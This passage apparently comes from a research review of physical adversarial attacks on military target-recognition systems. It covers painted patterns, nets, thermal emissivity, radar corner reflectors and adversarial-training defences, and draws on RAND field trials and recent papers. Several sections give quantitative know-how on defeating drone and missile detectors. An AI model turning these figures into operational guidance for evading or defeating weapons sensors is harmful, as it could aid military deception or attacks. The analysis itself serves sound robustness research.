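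Lou and colleagues also found that a simulator can reverse the order of choice without anyone noticing, so that the paint is in effect chosen after the viewing direction. Their previous method rendered scenes in a way that let a surface's stored colour vary with the viewing direction. Optimization then produced different patterns on the same car panel when it was seen from different sides, which no single coat of paint could have reproduced. They fixed this by storing the surface's colour separately from the light that falls on it. Anyone who judges a physical attack by its simulated results should check that the simulation used the same paint for all views.

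### Printable colours and usable panels

A printer cannot reproduce every colour that simulated paint can have. Wang and colleagues describe two common ways to account for the limits of printers and cameras. One penalizes colours that are far from a list of printable ones. The other penalizes abrupt differences between neighbouring points, which cameras do not capture reliably. The lists of printable colours are usually generic, so Shrestha and colleagues measured a particular printer by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colours. The printed colours were on average about 46% less vivid than the requested ones.

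They then defined five levels of realism, each of which keeps all the restrictions of the one before:

1. The pattern may contain any pixel values.
2. It may contain only details coarse enough for the camera to record.
3. It must also consist mostly of even areas of colour.
4. It must also use only colours from a fixed list of inks.
5. It must also stay close to an ordinary cargo marking.

With a pattern 1.2 metres wide, these restrictions reduced the number of values the attacker could set from 196,608 to 378, and the success rate fell from 4.2% to 0.1%. With a pattern 2 metres wide, the success rate from nearly overhead fell from 55.5% to 22.3%, even though the restricted version had twice as many optimization steps.

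However, measured colours did not always weaken the attack. With every other setting kept the same, using the real printer's inks instead of an idealized set of evenly spaced colours made the pattern more effective against three of six segmentation models, raising success from 65.5% to 77.5% in one case. It made the pattern less effective against another kind of segmentation model and against two of four detectors. This does not contradict the containment principle, because the measured inks were not a subset of the idealized colours and the search does not find the best possible pattern for either set.

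The same study supports the view that ordinary deception accounts for much of the effect. The four detectors missed 2.9% to 6.8% of vehicles carrying an optimized pattern and 1.1% to 4.9% of vehicles carrying an ordinary marking of the same size. Optimizing the pattern raised the miss rate by at most 2.6 percentage points. A trial that reports only the optimized pattern's success overstates the algorithm's contribution, because some of the misses come from covering part of the roof.

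Shrestha and colleagues printed a pattern, stuck it on two toy vehicles and photographed each vehicle with and without it. In the 21 pairs of photographs taken from an equivalent height within the simulated range, the pattern never stopped the detector from finding the vehicle. With no success in 21 independent attempts, the true success rate could be as high as $1-0.05^{1/21}$, or 13.3%, at 95% confidence. The simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the test was too small to contradict it.

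### Curved bodies and hanging nets

A pattern designed on a flat sheet distorts when it is wrapped around a vehicle. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, show that a poor mapping from the sheet to the body stretches some parts of the pattern and squeezes others. They reduced the distortion by redrawing the mapping point by point, but some always remains because a curved surface cannot be flattened completely. They also point out that a car looks very different from different sides. A repeating pattern on cloth has hidden people from detectors at many angles, but it is harder to find one that suits both the front and the side of a car.

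Nets add uncertainty for the attacker because wind and rain change their folds. The crew chooses the net and its poles, so both belong to $a$, but the net's exact shape belongs partly to $c$. An optimized pattern therefore has to work however the net hangs. An ordinary net depends less on its exact shape, since it mainly hides the vehicle's edges and breaks up its outline, which it can do in almost any position.

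An attacker can project light onto a vehicle without attaching anything to it, and can switch the projection on and off. But Wang and colleagues note that ambient light interferes with such attacks, which limits their practical use. In strong daylight, the projection would have to be bright enough to show up against sunlight.

### How many pixels a pattern fills

A sensor cannot record details that are much smaller than the area one pixel covers. If an object of width $L$ faces the camera at distance $d$, it fills about

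$$L_{\text{px}}=\frac{F\,L}{d}\quad\text{pixels, where}\quad F=\frac{W}{2\tan(\theta/2)}.$$

Here $W$ is the width of the image in pixels and $\theta$ is the horizontal field of view. For a camera with an image 1,920 pixels wide and an assumed field of view of 70 degrees, $F$ is about 1,371. At 100 feet (30.5 metres), a square patch 1 metre wide is about 45 pixels across and covers roughly 2,000 pixels. At 400 feet, it is about 11 pixels across and covers about 126.

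At 100 feet, each pixel covers about 2.2 centimetres of the patch, and at 400 feet about 8.9. A camera can resolve stripes only if each pair of light and dark stripes spans at least two pixels. Stripes 5 centimetres wide form pairs 10 centimetres wide, so the camera can resolve them at 100 feet. At 400 feet, a pair would need to be at least 17.8 centimetres wide, so these stripes blur into an even colour. The patch also looks narrower in one direction when seen at a slant, shrinking to half its width at 60 degrees from head-on.

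Distance also affects the classifier, because the vehicle looks smaller in the image. A tank 7 metres long spans about 315 pixels at 100 feet and 79 at 400. A network may still recognize the tank at 79 pixels, even after a pattern that depends on fine detail has disappeared. Large areas of colour remain visible at both distances, which favours coarse optimized patterns and ordinary camouflage over the faint, detailed patterns of the pixel test.

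Simulated tests by Shrestha and colleagues support this. Viewed from nearly overhead, their printable pattern succeeded in 69.1% of cases at heights of 19 to 30 metres but in 3.6% at 50 to 63 metres. The success rate also fell from 28.9% within 10 degrees of the vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. The drop with angle is weaker evidence, because the researchers optimized the pattern only for views from almost directly above.

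These distances depend on the weapon's lens. With a lens that narrows the same camera's field of view to 7 degrees, the 1-metre patch would appear about 129 pixels wide at 400 feet. The weapon's designer chooses the lens, so a crew that doesn't know the lens cannot calculate the range at which its pattern will work. A missile also flies towards its target, so the pattern would have to keep working as it grows in the image from a few pixels to hundreds.

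### Heat

Thermal cameras record heat radiation that the vehicle gives off and some that it reflects. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) points out that attacks based on colour and texture therefore do not carry over to these cameras. Two stripes of different colours look the same to a thermal camera if they have the same temperature and emissivity, a measure from 0 to 1 of how readily a surface gives off heat radiation.

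A surface with emissivity $e$ and temperature $T_s$, surrounded by objects at temperature $T_0$, appears to have a temperature of roughly

$$T_{\text{app}}=\big(e\,T_s^4+(1-e)\,T_0^4\big)^{1/4},$$

with all temperatures in kelvin. Consider an engine cover at 47 °C that reflects a cold sky at −13 °C. If its emissivity is 0.95, it appears to be at about 45 °C. If its emissivity is 0.5, it appears to be at about 21 °C, although its actual temperature is the same. Real cameras record only part of the heat spectrum, so these figures are approximate. If clouds then warm the sky, the apparent temperature changes again, and the crew has no control over that.

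Heat also spreads, and *AdvDyn* notes that fine thermal patterns are hard to maintain because sharp boundaries blur and temperatures drift. One response is to use a few large shapes. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (Yong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the outline of a piece of heat-blocking material as the attacker's main design variable. An outline takes far fewer numbers to describe than a picture, so the attacker has less freedom.

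If a weapon uses both an ordinary and a thermal camera, the same $a$ has to work against both. A printed pattern that works in daylight may be invisible in the thermal image, and a heat-blocking sheet may stand out in the ordinary one.

### Radar echoes as a few bright points

A vehicle's radar image consists largely of strong echoes from corners, edges and flat plates. Radar engineers approximate the total echo $E$ as the sum of the echoes from $N$ such scatterers:

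$$E(\nu,\phi)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}E_i(\nu,\phi;\,q_i),$$

where $\nu$ is the radar frequency, $\phi$ is the look angle, and $q_i$ is a list of seven numbers that includes the scatterer's position, strength, length and orientation. Standard processing turns this sum into a SAR image.

Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, used this scattering model to define what an attacker can do. Their attacker can add only one, two or three scatterers and so sets at most 21 numbers, whereas a pixel attacker can change all 7,744 values in an 88-by-88-pixel image. They also required that each added echo be no stronger than the strongest echo from the vehicle.

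Researchers tested eight networks on 1,000 radar images of ten kinds of military vehicle, all of which the networks had classified correctly. One added scatterer fooled the networks in 53.7% of cases on average, two in 77.1% and three in 87.2%, so the classifiers were not safe even though the attacker had few choices. Attackers did much worse without access to the target network. Three scatterers computed on one network fooled another in 25.7% of cases on average.

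Some of the attack's success came from the way images were processed. Radar software often rescales an image so that its brightest point has a fixed value, so adding an echo brighter than the vehicle makes the whole vehicle darker. In a smaller test with one scatterer, letting the echo exceed the vehicle's strongest point by half a decibel raised the average success rate from 45.6% to 69.0%. A developer could remove this advantage by changing the rescaling method.

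Peng and colleagues also compared two forms of adversarial training. A network trained on pixel changes of up to 4/255 correctly classified 10.9% of images containing three added scatterers, hardly better than the 8.1% of an ordinary network. A network trained on added scatterers reached 46.3%.

These attacks have a large advantage over a real army because the researchers fitted the scatterers to each finished image, making them per-image attackers limited to physical changes. Lemeire and colleagues removed that advantage in their simulation by searching for one arrangement of reflectors that works when the attacker does not know the look angle. Given white-box access, their attack fooled the AConvNet network 69.1% of the time with four reflectors. Peng's group had reached 82.4% against the same type of network with only two scatterers. The two simulations differ in other ways, so the gap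 does not measure how much committing in advance lowers the success rate, but its direction is consistent with the inequality.

Neither group ran tests with a real radar. Peng's group left that to future work, and Lemeire and colleagues report that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack against SAR. The percentages show what would be physically possible if the models are accurate and someone could place the reflectors exactly.

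### Noise that nobody chooses

Every sensor adds some random error to its pixels. In the scene-variable model, this noise belongs to $c$, so a tester should average over it rather than search for the worst case. The errors may stay within the usual limit of 8/255, but their effects mostly cancel out, as in the earlier weighted-sum example. A pixel test that searches all perturbations within that limit therefore finds patterns that sensor noise will practically never produce.

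Noise still causes some errors by itself, at a rate that the earlier noise-distance formula relates to the nearest error. It can also spoil an attack. Peng and colleagues added noise to their attacked radar images, or smoothed them with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value among its neighbours. They then measured how often the eight networks were still wrong:

| Attack | No interference | Added noise | Median filter |
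|---|---|---|---|
| One added scatterer | 53.7% | 53.7% | 40.1% |
| Projected gradient descent, L-infinity limit | 42.4% | 30.2% | 3.1% |
| Smallest L2 change that causes an error | 96.1% | 30.5% | 4.4% |
| L2 attack designed for radar speckle | 80.0% | 79.5% | 69.2% |

The attack that makes the smallest possible change was the most successful until something disturbed the image. It moves the image only just across the boundary between two labels, so a little noise can move it back. The scatterer changes the image much more than it needs to, and noise did not affect its success. Not all pixel attacks are fragile, though. The one in the last row also has a norm limit, but it still worked under both kinds of interference because it changes the image up to that limit instead of stopping at the smallest change that works.

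An enemy who jams the sensor moves noise from $c$ into $a$, within the limits of the jammer's power. A simple jammer controls little more than the strength of the noise, and the random pattern still averages out as before. A more advanced jammer that receives the radar's pulses can learn where they come from and shape its reply accordingly. It can choose that reply after the look angle is known, whereas paint has to be applied beforehand.

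## Whether training against pixel changes protects against physical attacks

Paint and jamming usually change an image by far more than the pixel limit allows, but training a network to withstand changes within the limit might still help against them. If networks fail on faint changes because they are weak in general, this training should also make them harder to fool with paint. But if the critics are right that pixel limits pose the wrong problem, it should protect against little besides pixel changes. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) tests whether the protection extends to physical attacks.

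### Eyeglasses, stickers and patches

One network had to tell ten celebrities apart, and another sorted very small pictures of US traffic signs into 16 types. Without an attack, both were right almost 99% of the time. The eyeglass attack put computed colours in a spectacle frame that covered 6.5% of the picture. The sticker attack placed small computed rectangles on a stop sign. The patch attack pasted one square pattern onto every picture, at a random position and angle, to make the network return a chosen label.

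The attacker had white-box access, and the attacks were digital, with nothing printed. The glasses and sticker attacks fitted a new pattern to each picture, which a person wearing real glasses or placing real stickers could not do, while the patch attack had to use a single pattern for all pictures.

Wu and colleagues tested two defences built for norm-bounded changes. They used adversarial training with L-infinity limits between 4/255 and 32/255, and randomized smoothing, the method behind the certified radius, which classifies noisy copies of an image and takes a vote.

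Neither coped with the glasses. The best norm-trained network recognized fewer than 40% of faces under strong attacks, and fewer than 70% with no attack at all. Smoothing fell below 20% even under fairly weak attacks. The other results were more mixed. The table gives accuracy under attack for the version of each defence that the researchers selected as best for that test:

| Network | Stop signs with stickers | Faces, patch on 5% of picture | Faces, patch on 20% | Signs, patch on 5% | Signs, patch on 20% |
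|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.0% | 80.7% | 9.8% | 75.9% | 33.1% |
| Norm-trained | 42.5% | 48.3% | 23.5% | 86.9% | 51.1% |
| Randomized smoothing | 62.5% | 62.0% | 24.7% | 83.3% | 48.8% |
| Trained on rectangles | 90.5% | 98.7% | 81.2% | 90.7% | 72.3% |

Norm training helped with traffic signs, although the gain in the sticker test was seven signs out of only 40. With faces, all eight norm-trained networks did worse than the undefended one when the patch covered 5% of the picture. They all did better than it when the patch covered 20%, but none exceeded 29% accuracy.

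### Too hard, or the wrong problem?

Wu and colleagues considered two explanations. Resisting norm-bounded changes might be so difficult that the training never really succeeded, or the training might have succeeded at a task too different from resisting physical attacks.

To decide between the two explanations, they attacked the same kinds of defended network with the pixel changes the defences were meant to resist. At a limit of 8/255, the sign network trained at 16/255 was right 86.8% of the time, and the ordinary network 24.7%. The corresponding face network scored 73.6%, and the ordinary one 0%. A face network withstood L2 changes of size 3 in 83.0% of cases with smoothing and 3.2% without it. The training had worked against pixel changes, so they favoured the second explanation.

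The glasses may have succeeded partly because they were a much bigger change than any in the smoothing test, and not only because they were a different kind of change. A spectacle frame covering 6.5% of a 224 by 224 colour picture contains about 9,800 colour values. If each changes by 0.3, the change has an L2 size of about 30, ten times the largest L2 change in the smoothing test.

Raising the pixel limit to match the size of physical changes does not work. At a limit of 32/255, the norm-trained sign networks misread more than 90% of unaltered stop signs. Training becomes too hard at that limit because the network must handle large changes across the whole image, whereas a sticker makes large changes in only one place.

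### Training on rectangles

Wu and colleagues therefore trained networks against an attacker who may place one rectangle anywhere in the picture and fill it with a computed pattern. If $r$ is the rectangle's position and $M_r$ sets all changes outside it to zero, the developer solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{r,\ \|\delta\|_\infty\le\beta}L(\theta,\,x+M_r\delta,\,y)\Big],$$

where $\beta$ is half the brightness range, sixteen times the usual limit of 8/255. Trying every pattern in every position would take too long. The computer instead slides a plain grey rectangle across the picture, keeps the position that raises the loss most, and then runs projected gradient descent inside it. A faster version checks only the positions where the loss is most sensitive to changes.

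The rectangle covered about 10% of a face or 5% of a sign. Training against it also helped against attacks of other shapes, including the glasses, the scattered stickers and a heart covering 8% of the face. The face networks lost little or no accuracy on unattacked faces as a result, but the sign network that did best against stickers fell from 98.7% to 92.5% on unattacked signs.

This defence also has limits. When the patch grew to 25% of the face, the accuracy of the network that had scored 81.2% fell to 24.2%. Against pixel changes of 4/255, the rectangle-trained face networks scored 0.4% to 3.4%, about the same as the undefended network's 1.7%. The method also assumes that an attacker keeps the covered area small to avoid suspicion, but a crew draping a net over a whole tank has no reason to do so.

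Training a detector on adversarial patches can fail to fully protect it even against new patches. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) describes several rounds in which researchers optimized patches against the detector YOLOv10 and then retrained it on them. Retraining helped, but the retrained detectors only partly recovered against the next round of patches.

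Radar provides the cleanest comparison. Besides the test with three added scatterers described earlier, Peng and colleagues tried the same network, trained in three ways, against one scatterer and against pixel changes:

| Training of the radar network | Accuracy under pixel attack (4/255) | Accuracy with one added scatterer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.9% | 39.6% |
| On pixel changes | 86.5% | 39.3% |
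| On added scatterers | 13.4% | 80.8% |

Training against pixel changes doubled the network's accuracy under pixel attack but didn't help against a single false echo. Training against added scatterers helped against false echoes but made the network less accurate under pixel attack than one trained against neither. This suggests that the two attacks exploit different weaknesses, since training against one would otherwise probably help at least a little against the other.

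### Detectors that do benefit

Pixel training did better in recent work on person detectors. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on photographs of people with a computed patch added digitally, and on simulated people in clothing covered with a computed pattern. The attacker had full knowledge of each detector. The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses people or reports people who are not there. "Combined" training uses both computed patches and pixel changes of up to 4/255 across the whole picture.

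| Detector | Training | Patch | Repeating pattern on clothes | Camouflage-like pattern on clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| | Pixel changes | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| | Combined | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| FCOS | Ordinary | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| | Pixel changes | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| | Combined | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
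| | Pixel changes | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| | Combined | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

Training against pixel changes helped Faster R-CNN against all three attacks. Ten defences designed for patches scored at most 6.0 against the patterned clothes, far below the pixel-trained detector. But the benefit depended on the detector. Pixel training nearly halved FCOS's score against the patch and gave DN-DETR no protection against either kind of clothing.

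Training on pixel changes also seems to add protection that training on patches alone does not. When Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN only on patches, it scored 1.6 against the repeating pattern. Adding faint changes across the whole picture raised the score to 24.9, and choosing the most damaging parts of each patch raised it to about 60. Using bigger patches made the results worse, possibly because they hid too much of the person for the detector to learn from. Faint changes across the whole picture may therefore be useful in training against attacks that cover most of an object, even though no enemy would make them.

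Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), from the same Tsinghua University laboratory, then tested printed clothes in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*. They filmed two people turning around in shirts and trousers with computed patterns. Clothes designed against an ordinary Faster R-CNN hid the wearer from it in 96.1% of frames, but from a pixel-trained version in only 5.5%. Clothes designed against the pixel-trained version itself hid the wearer from it in 76.6% of frames.

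For a weapon, the difference between 5.5% and 76.6% may matter more than either figure. If an army knows nothing about a missile's software and designs its patterns on an ordinary network, the patterns could fail against a pixel-trained one, but most of that protection may disappear if the army captures the missile. The experiment didn't test the intermediate case, in which the army designs its patterns on a substitute network that it has pixel-trained itself. The pixel-trained detector also didn't benefit from distance as most of the other defended detectors did, probably because it detected small objects poorly. A missile often has to find its target while the target is still small in the image.

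The clothing results are also less favourable than the simulated ones. Li's group limited the attacker to patterns that repeat or resemble camouflage. When Zhang's group instead let the computer set every point of the fabric, a Faster R-CNN trained against pixel changes scored only 6.0 in simulation, compared with 0.03 for the ordinary version.

### Cars seen from above

Aerial pictures are closer to what a drone's camera records, but developers often have few labelled ones. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) trained a car detector on 780 pictures from a camera above a side street and attacked it with patches on car roofs. With randomized smoothing, the detector's average confidence was 0.91 for cars without a patch but only 0.46 for cars with an unoptimized patch of random colours, which is below the 0.50 threshold for counting a car as found. The paper omits the results for adversarial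 training because it was too unstable with so little data, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well such training works when it succeeds.

A simpler method did much better. The researchers blacked out everything except the cars in many training pictures and pasted random patches onto the cars. Against patches computed with knowledge of the defence, the detector trained this way had an average confidence of 0.62, compared with 0.14 for a detector with ordinary training on the same street. Most of the gain came from removing the background, which suggests that the ordinary detector had relied on the street as well as the car. Against a real printed patch designed without knowledge of the defence, the defended detector's confidence was 0.75 and the ordinary detector's was 0.38. Stronger versions of the attack lowered the defended detector's confidence to 0.48, just below the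 threshold.

All of these detectors used ordinary cameras, so the results may not hold for thermal sights.

### Attacks the developer did not foresee

A developer cannot know whether the enemy will use patches, nets or something new. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, therefore took networks trained against pixel changes and tested them on attacks absent from their training, such as computer-generated snow, fog and warping. On their scale, a score of 100 means that a network did about as well as networks trained on the attack it faced.

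An ordinary network scored 14.0 on the unforeseen attacks. Training against pixel changes with a limit of 4/255 tripled this to 42.3. Raising the limit to 16/255 improved the score on pixel attacks from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered the score on unforeseen attacks to 37.5. Pixel training therefore gave some protection against other attacks, but raising the limit too far reduced that protection even as the pixel score improved, as expected from Goodhart's law.

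Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues later expanded the paper under the same title, with eight unforeseen attacks and larger networks. The table shows plain accuracy:

| Network | Pixel attack (4/255) | Average over eight unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, pixel-trained | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ViT-base, pixel-trained | 57.1% | 25.8% |
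| DINOv2 ViT-large, ordinary | 15.3% | 27.7% |

DINOv2 learned from a very large collection of images without any adversarial training, and on average it did slightly better on the unforeseen attacks than the pixel-trained ViT-base. The results differed widely between attacks. DINOv2 scored 46.2% and ViT-base 8.1% against an attack that overlaid coloured polygons on the picture, which is perhaps the closest of the eight to camouflage. Against an attack that altered the picture's JPEG compression, DINOv2 scored 14.3% and ViT-base 52.6%. The two networks also differ in size and training data, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of pixel training, but it shows that a network can become more resistant to unfamiliar attacks without it. All these networks date from 2023 or earlier, and every attack was digital.

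### What a pixel score predicts

Most of these experiments test whether training a network to resist pixel changes also makes it resist physical attacks, and the results range from a large benefit to harm. They do not settle whether a network's score on a pixel test predicts its resistance to physical attacks, because the score could be a good predictor even if training to raise it doesn't help. To find out, researchers would have to take many networks that were not trained to resist pixel changes and check whether those with better pixel scores also resist physical attacks better.

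The table above suggests that accuracy under pixel attack, the usual score, would be a poor predictor of accuracy under unforeseen attacks. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-V2-large both score 0.0% under pixel attack, although one is twelve times as accurate as the other under unforeseen attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues found a correlation between the two scores across all their networks, but some of those networks were trained against pixel changes, so part of the correlation may reflect that training. A finer measure, such as the smallest pixel change that causes an error, might separate ordinary networks that all score zero at a fixed limit.

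Replacing the pixel test with a noise test, as Ford and colleagues recommended, may not solve the problem. In the aerial benchmark by Mei and colleagues, the detector YOLOv5 came first under six of seven kinds of simulated noise and bad weather, but it was not among the top five under two of the four patch attacks.

A tester who sees a score near zero can therefore conclude that the network probably had no adversarial training and that an intruder on the data link could defeat it. The tester learns almost nothing about how well the network will resist painted patterns. A high score is good evidence that the network resists pixel changes, and some evidence that patterns designed on an ordinary substitute network will fail against it. But if the enemy has the software, the tester cannot tell from a high score whether the network is safer from a painted patch than one without adversarial training.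 If two networks both had pixel training, the one with the higher score may be the worse choice against other kinds of attack.

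## How optimized attacks have fared outside the laboratory

Most of the attacks described so far were run on a computer, where fading, folding and blurring occur only if the simulation includes them. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues at RAND took printed patches outdoors to see how much of their effect would survive. They also simulated a radar attack and measured how much an enemy gains from knowing the software. Their detectors are now old, but they used a full-size vehicle, unlike the later vehicle studies discussed below.

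### A Jeep in the desert

The RAND team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a property with buildings, dense foliage and open high desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They attached printed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route.

Three Faster R-CNN detectors analysed the footage. Two had been trained on overhead images of towns and cities, and one on drone footage of a Humvee in a desert. The attackers had white-box access to all three.

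When the team digitally pasted the patches into the detectors' training images, detection fell to nearly zero. The printed patches had much less effect. In the team's examples from about 100 feet, two of the detectors drew boxes around two separate objects instead of one Jeep. Above roughly 100 feet, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve their patterns.

Printing and distance may not explain the whole difference. The physical test also used new footage of a Jeep, a vehicle none of the detectors had a category for, in terrain unfamiliar to two of them. One detector often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch. Pasting the same patches digitally into the Jeep footage would have separated these causes. RAND also gives no success rate for the printed patches, and its examples show mild failures. Splitting a Jeep into two boxes lowers a detector's score,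 but a missile that steered towards either box would still hit the Jeep.

Zhang and colleagues infer that hiding from distant surveillance would require patches at least as large as football fields, which would suit only targets that rarely move. With the same lens, a patch seen from 25,000 feet would have to be 250 times as wide as one seen from 100 feet to fill as many pixels. But the Jeep's image would shrink by the same factor, so a surveillance aircraft would need a longer lens to find it. That lens would also enlarge the patch's image.

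The 100-foot limit therefore applies to one camera and one set of patches. But a vehicle can stay recognizable after the pattern on it has blurred. RAND suggests using this by running separate detectors on enlarged and reduced copies of each image, since one patch is unlikely to fool them all.

### One correct frame every 3.3 seconds

RAND also argues that video would expose a moving vehicle even if its patch worked 99% of the time. The 99% is an assumption, not a result of the Jeep trial. Let $r$ be the number of frames per second and $q$ the share of frames in which the detector finds the vehicle. If errors in different frames are independent, the average time between correct frames is

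$$T=\frac{1}{rq}=\frac{1}{30\times 0.01}\approx 3.3\text{ seconds}.$$

The vehicle would then have a chance of only $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%, of staying hidden for 10 seconds.

Independence is unlikely, however. Neighbouring frames are a thirtieth of a second apart and show almost the same view in the same light. In the Jeep trial, the effect of the patches depended heavily on the drone's height, and Lou and colleagues found that optimized car patterns fail at particular angles. Correct frames should therefore tend to come in runs. If a run lasts $b$ frames on average and 1% of all frames are still correct, a new run starts every $b/(rq)$ seconds on average:

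| Average length of a run of correct frames | Average time from one run to the next |
|---|---|
| 1 frame | 3.3 seconds |
| 10 frames (a third of a second) | 33 seconds |
| 30 frames (1 second) | 100 seconds |
| 300 frames (10 seconds) | 17 minutes |

A vehicle that a drone watches for half a minute could therefore escape detection much more often than RAND's figure suggests. But when the pattern does fail, it fails for several frames in a row, which helps software that ignores single detections to avoid false alarms. If the software waits for two correct frames in a row and errors are independent, the average wait is 10,100 frames, or 5.6 minutes. If results instead come in runs of 30 frames, a run of correct ones starts about every 100 seconds. The 3.3 seconds is thus a realistic warning time only if errors are independent and the software acts on a single frame.

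Zhang and colleagues expect a "clever processing algorithm" to connect such glimpses into a track, but their own case study describes software that discarded earlier observations. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. In the last 5.6 seconds before impact, the software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times. Each change erased the record of earlier movement, leaving too little history to predict that the pedestrian would cross the car's path. Uber later changed the software to keep that history. Nobody had attacked the car, but a pattern that only makes the label keep changing could cause a similar failure in a weapon that discards its history the same way.

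### Radar reflectors

RAND's radar trial was a simulation. The team trained a detector to find and name ten types of military vehicle, using an existing SAR dataset that combines pictures of vehicles with larger radar scenes. They then added the computed echo of a corner reflector, a metal object that sends radar pulses straight back. A reflector one foot wide can return as much energy as a target of 500 square metres.

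| Test images | Average precision |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32% |
| Reflectors scattered at random | 57% |
| Reflector at the centre of each vehicle, after retraining | 56% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reflectors are a poor way to hide, because the defender can retrain the classifier and the bright spots attract attention. The retraining result is encouraging but covers only a reflector in a position the defender already knew. The network that Peng and colleagues trained on images with added scatterers still misclassified more than half of the images when the attacker could fit three scatterers to each one.

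The main RAND test also involved hardly any optimization, because the team put a reflector in the middle of each vehicle. It is therefore better evidence about ordinary deception than about computed attacks. In a separate test on a few images, the team tried every possible position for three reflectors and found that they did the most damage when concentrated near a single vehicle.

### What secrecy is worth

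To test how an attacker's knowledge affects success, the RAND team trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs. They attacked it with the one-step pixel method of Goodfellow and colleagues, varying what the attacker knew. An attacker without access to the network had to build a substitute and rely on attacks designed against it also working on the original.

| Attacker's knowledge | Accuracy |
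|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
| The whole network | 8% |
| Training data and design | 10% |
| Design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

An attacker with full access pushed the network's accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing. An attacker who knew nothing still lowered accuracy by 55 percentage points, compared with 65 for full access. When the team blurred the stand-in's training images to imitate an enemy with a different camera, accuracy rose only from 18% to 20%.

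This trial used a norm-bounded attack in place of real ones, although RAND had assumed that a battlefield enemy could not edit pixels. It measured how well a pixel attack transfers between small networks, which is weak evidence of how well paint would transfer between missile seekers. RAND also warns that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that any substitute model may closely resemble the target. Secrecy mattered far more in the clothing experiment described earlier, because the pixel-trained detector lost most of its protection once the designers of the clothes had access to it.

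The team also tried keeping spare networks to swap in if an enemy stole the one in use. They had to split the training data into thirds to make three independent networks. These networks were weaker and scored only 10% to 12% against an attacker with no knowledge of them. The full network scored 8% against an attacker who had stolen it, so swapping after a theft would have gained 2 to 4 percentage points.

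### From simulated cars to model cars

Studies from 2025 and 2026 report stronger physical attacks than RAND achieved. Liang, Liang and colleagues (*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, 2025) and Lou and colleagues covered whole cars with computed patterns. Fang, Gong and colleagues (*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, 2026) made vehicles resemble their surroundings while attacking the detector. Yan, Liu and colleagues (*VFACamou*, 2026) designed clothes to hide a person from drones.

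| Study | Physical object | Views | Detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 1:24 model car | Simulation: full circles at eight elevations. Model: full circles, with three elevations and three distances tested | YOLOv3 with white-box access, five others by transfer |
| Lou and colleagues | 1:24 model car | 4,320 simulated images and about 1,200 photographs per pattern | Eight in simulation, YOLOv3 on the model |
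| Fang and colleagues | 3D-printed models 18 cm long | 1,128 digital test images, 15 projected images | Four detectors digitally, Faster R-CNN on the models |
| Yan and colleagues | One person in printed clothes | Drone video | Eight in simulation, five outdoors |

In simulation, the pattern by Liang and colleagues cut YOLOv3's average precision from 90.2% to 2.2%, averaged over elevation angles from 0 to 60 degrees. The detector still scored 12.5% at ground level, but zero from 15 degrees upwards. The researchers attribute the ground-level score to the tyres, which the pattern did not cover and which are a strong clue that the object is a car. They found the printed pattern less effective than the simulated one.

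Lou and colleagues allow a closer comparison, because they tested several patterns both in simulation and as stickers on a model car. The table gives YOLOv3's average precision, with patterns by other teams under their usual abbreviations. The last two columns express each pattern's effect as a share of the score without a pattern:

| Pattern | Simulation | Model car | Drop in simulation | Drop on model car |
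|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 91.3% | | |
| DTA | 34.6% | 83.3% | 34% | 9% |
| ACTIVE | 19.3% | 32.8% | 63% | 64% |
| GRAC | 15.2% | 62.7% | 71% | 31% |
| Liang and colleagues | 12.1% | 56.2% | 77% | 38% |
| RAUCA-E2E | 11.2% | 34.5% | 79% | 62% |
| Lou and colleagues | 2.3% | 28.4% | 96% | 69% |

The simulation was harder for the detector even without a pattern, probably because it included fog, darkness and views from straight above. Relative drops correct for this only roughly, so small differences between the last two columns mean little, but the larger ones are still informative. The pattern by Liang and colleagues lost about half of its effect on the model car, whereas ACTIVE lost none. ACTIVE was weaker than GRAC in simulation but much stronger on the model car, so an army that chose its paint by simulated scores alone could pick a less effective pattern.

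Jiawei Liang is an author of both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method probably does not explain the poor result for the pattern by Liang and colleagues. With that pattern on the model car, YOLOv3's score rose from 23.5% in normal light to 63.5% in strong light and 81.5% in low light. With Lou and colleagues' own pattern, which they had optimized under varying light, the score stayed between 18.5% and 36.4%.

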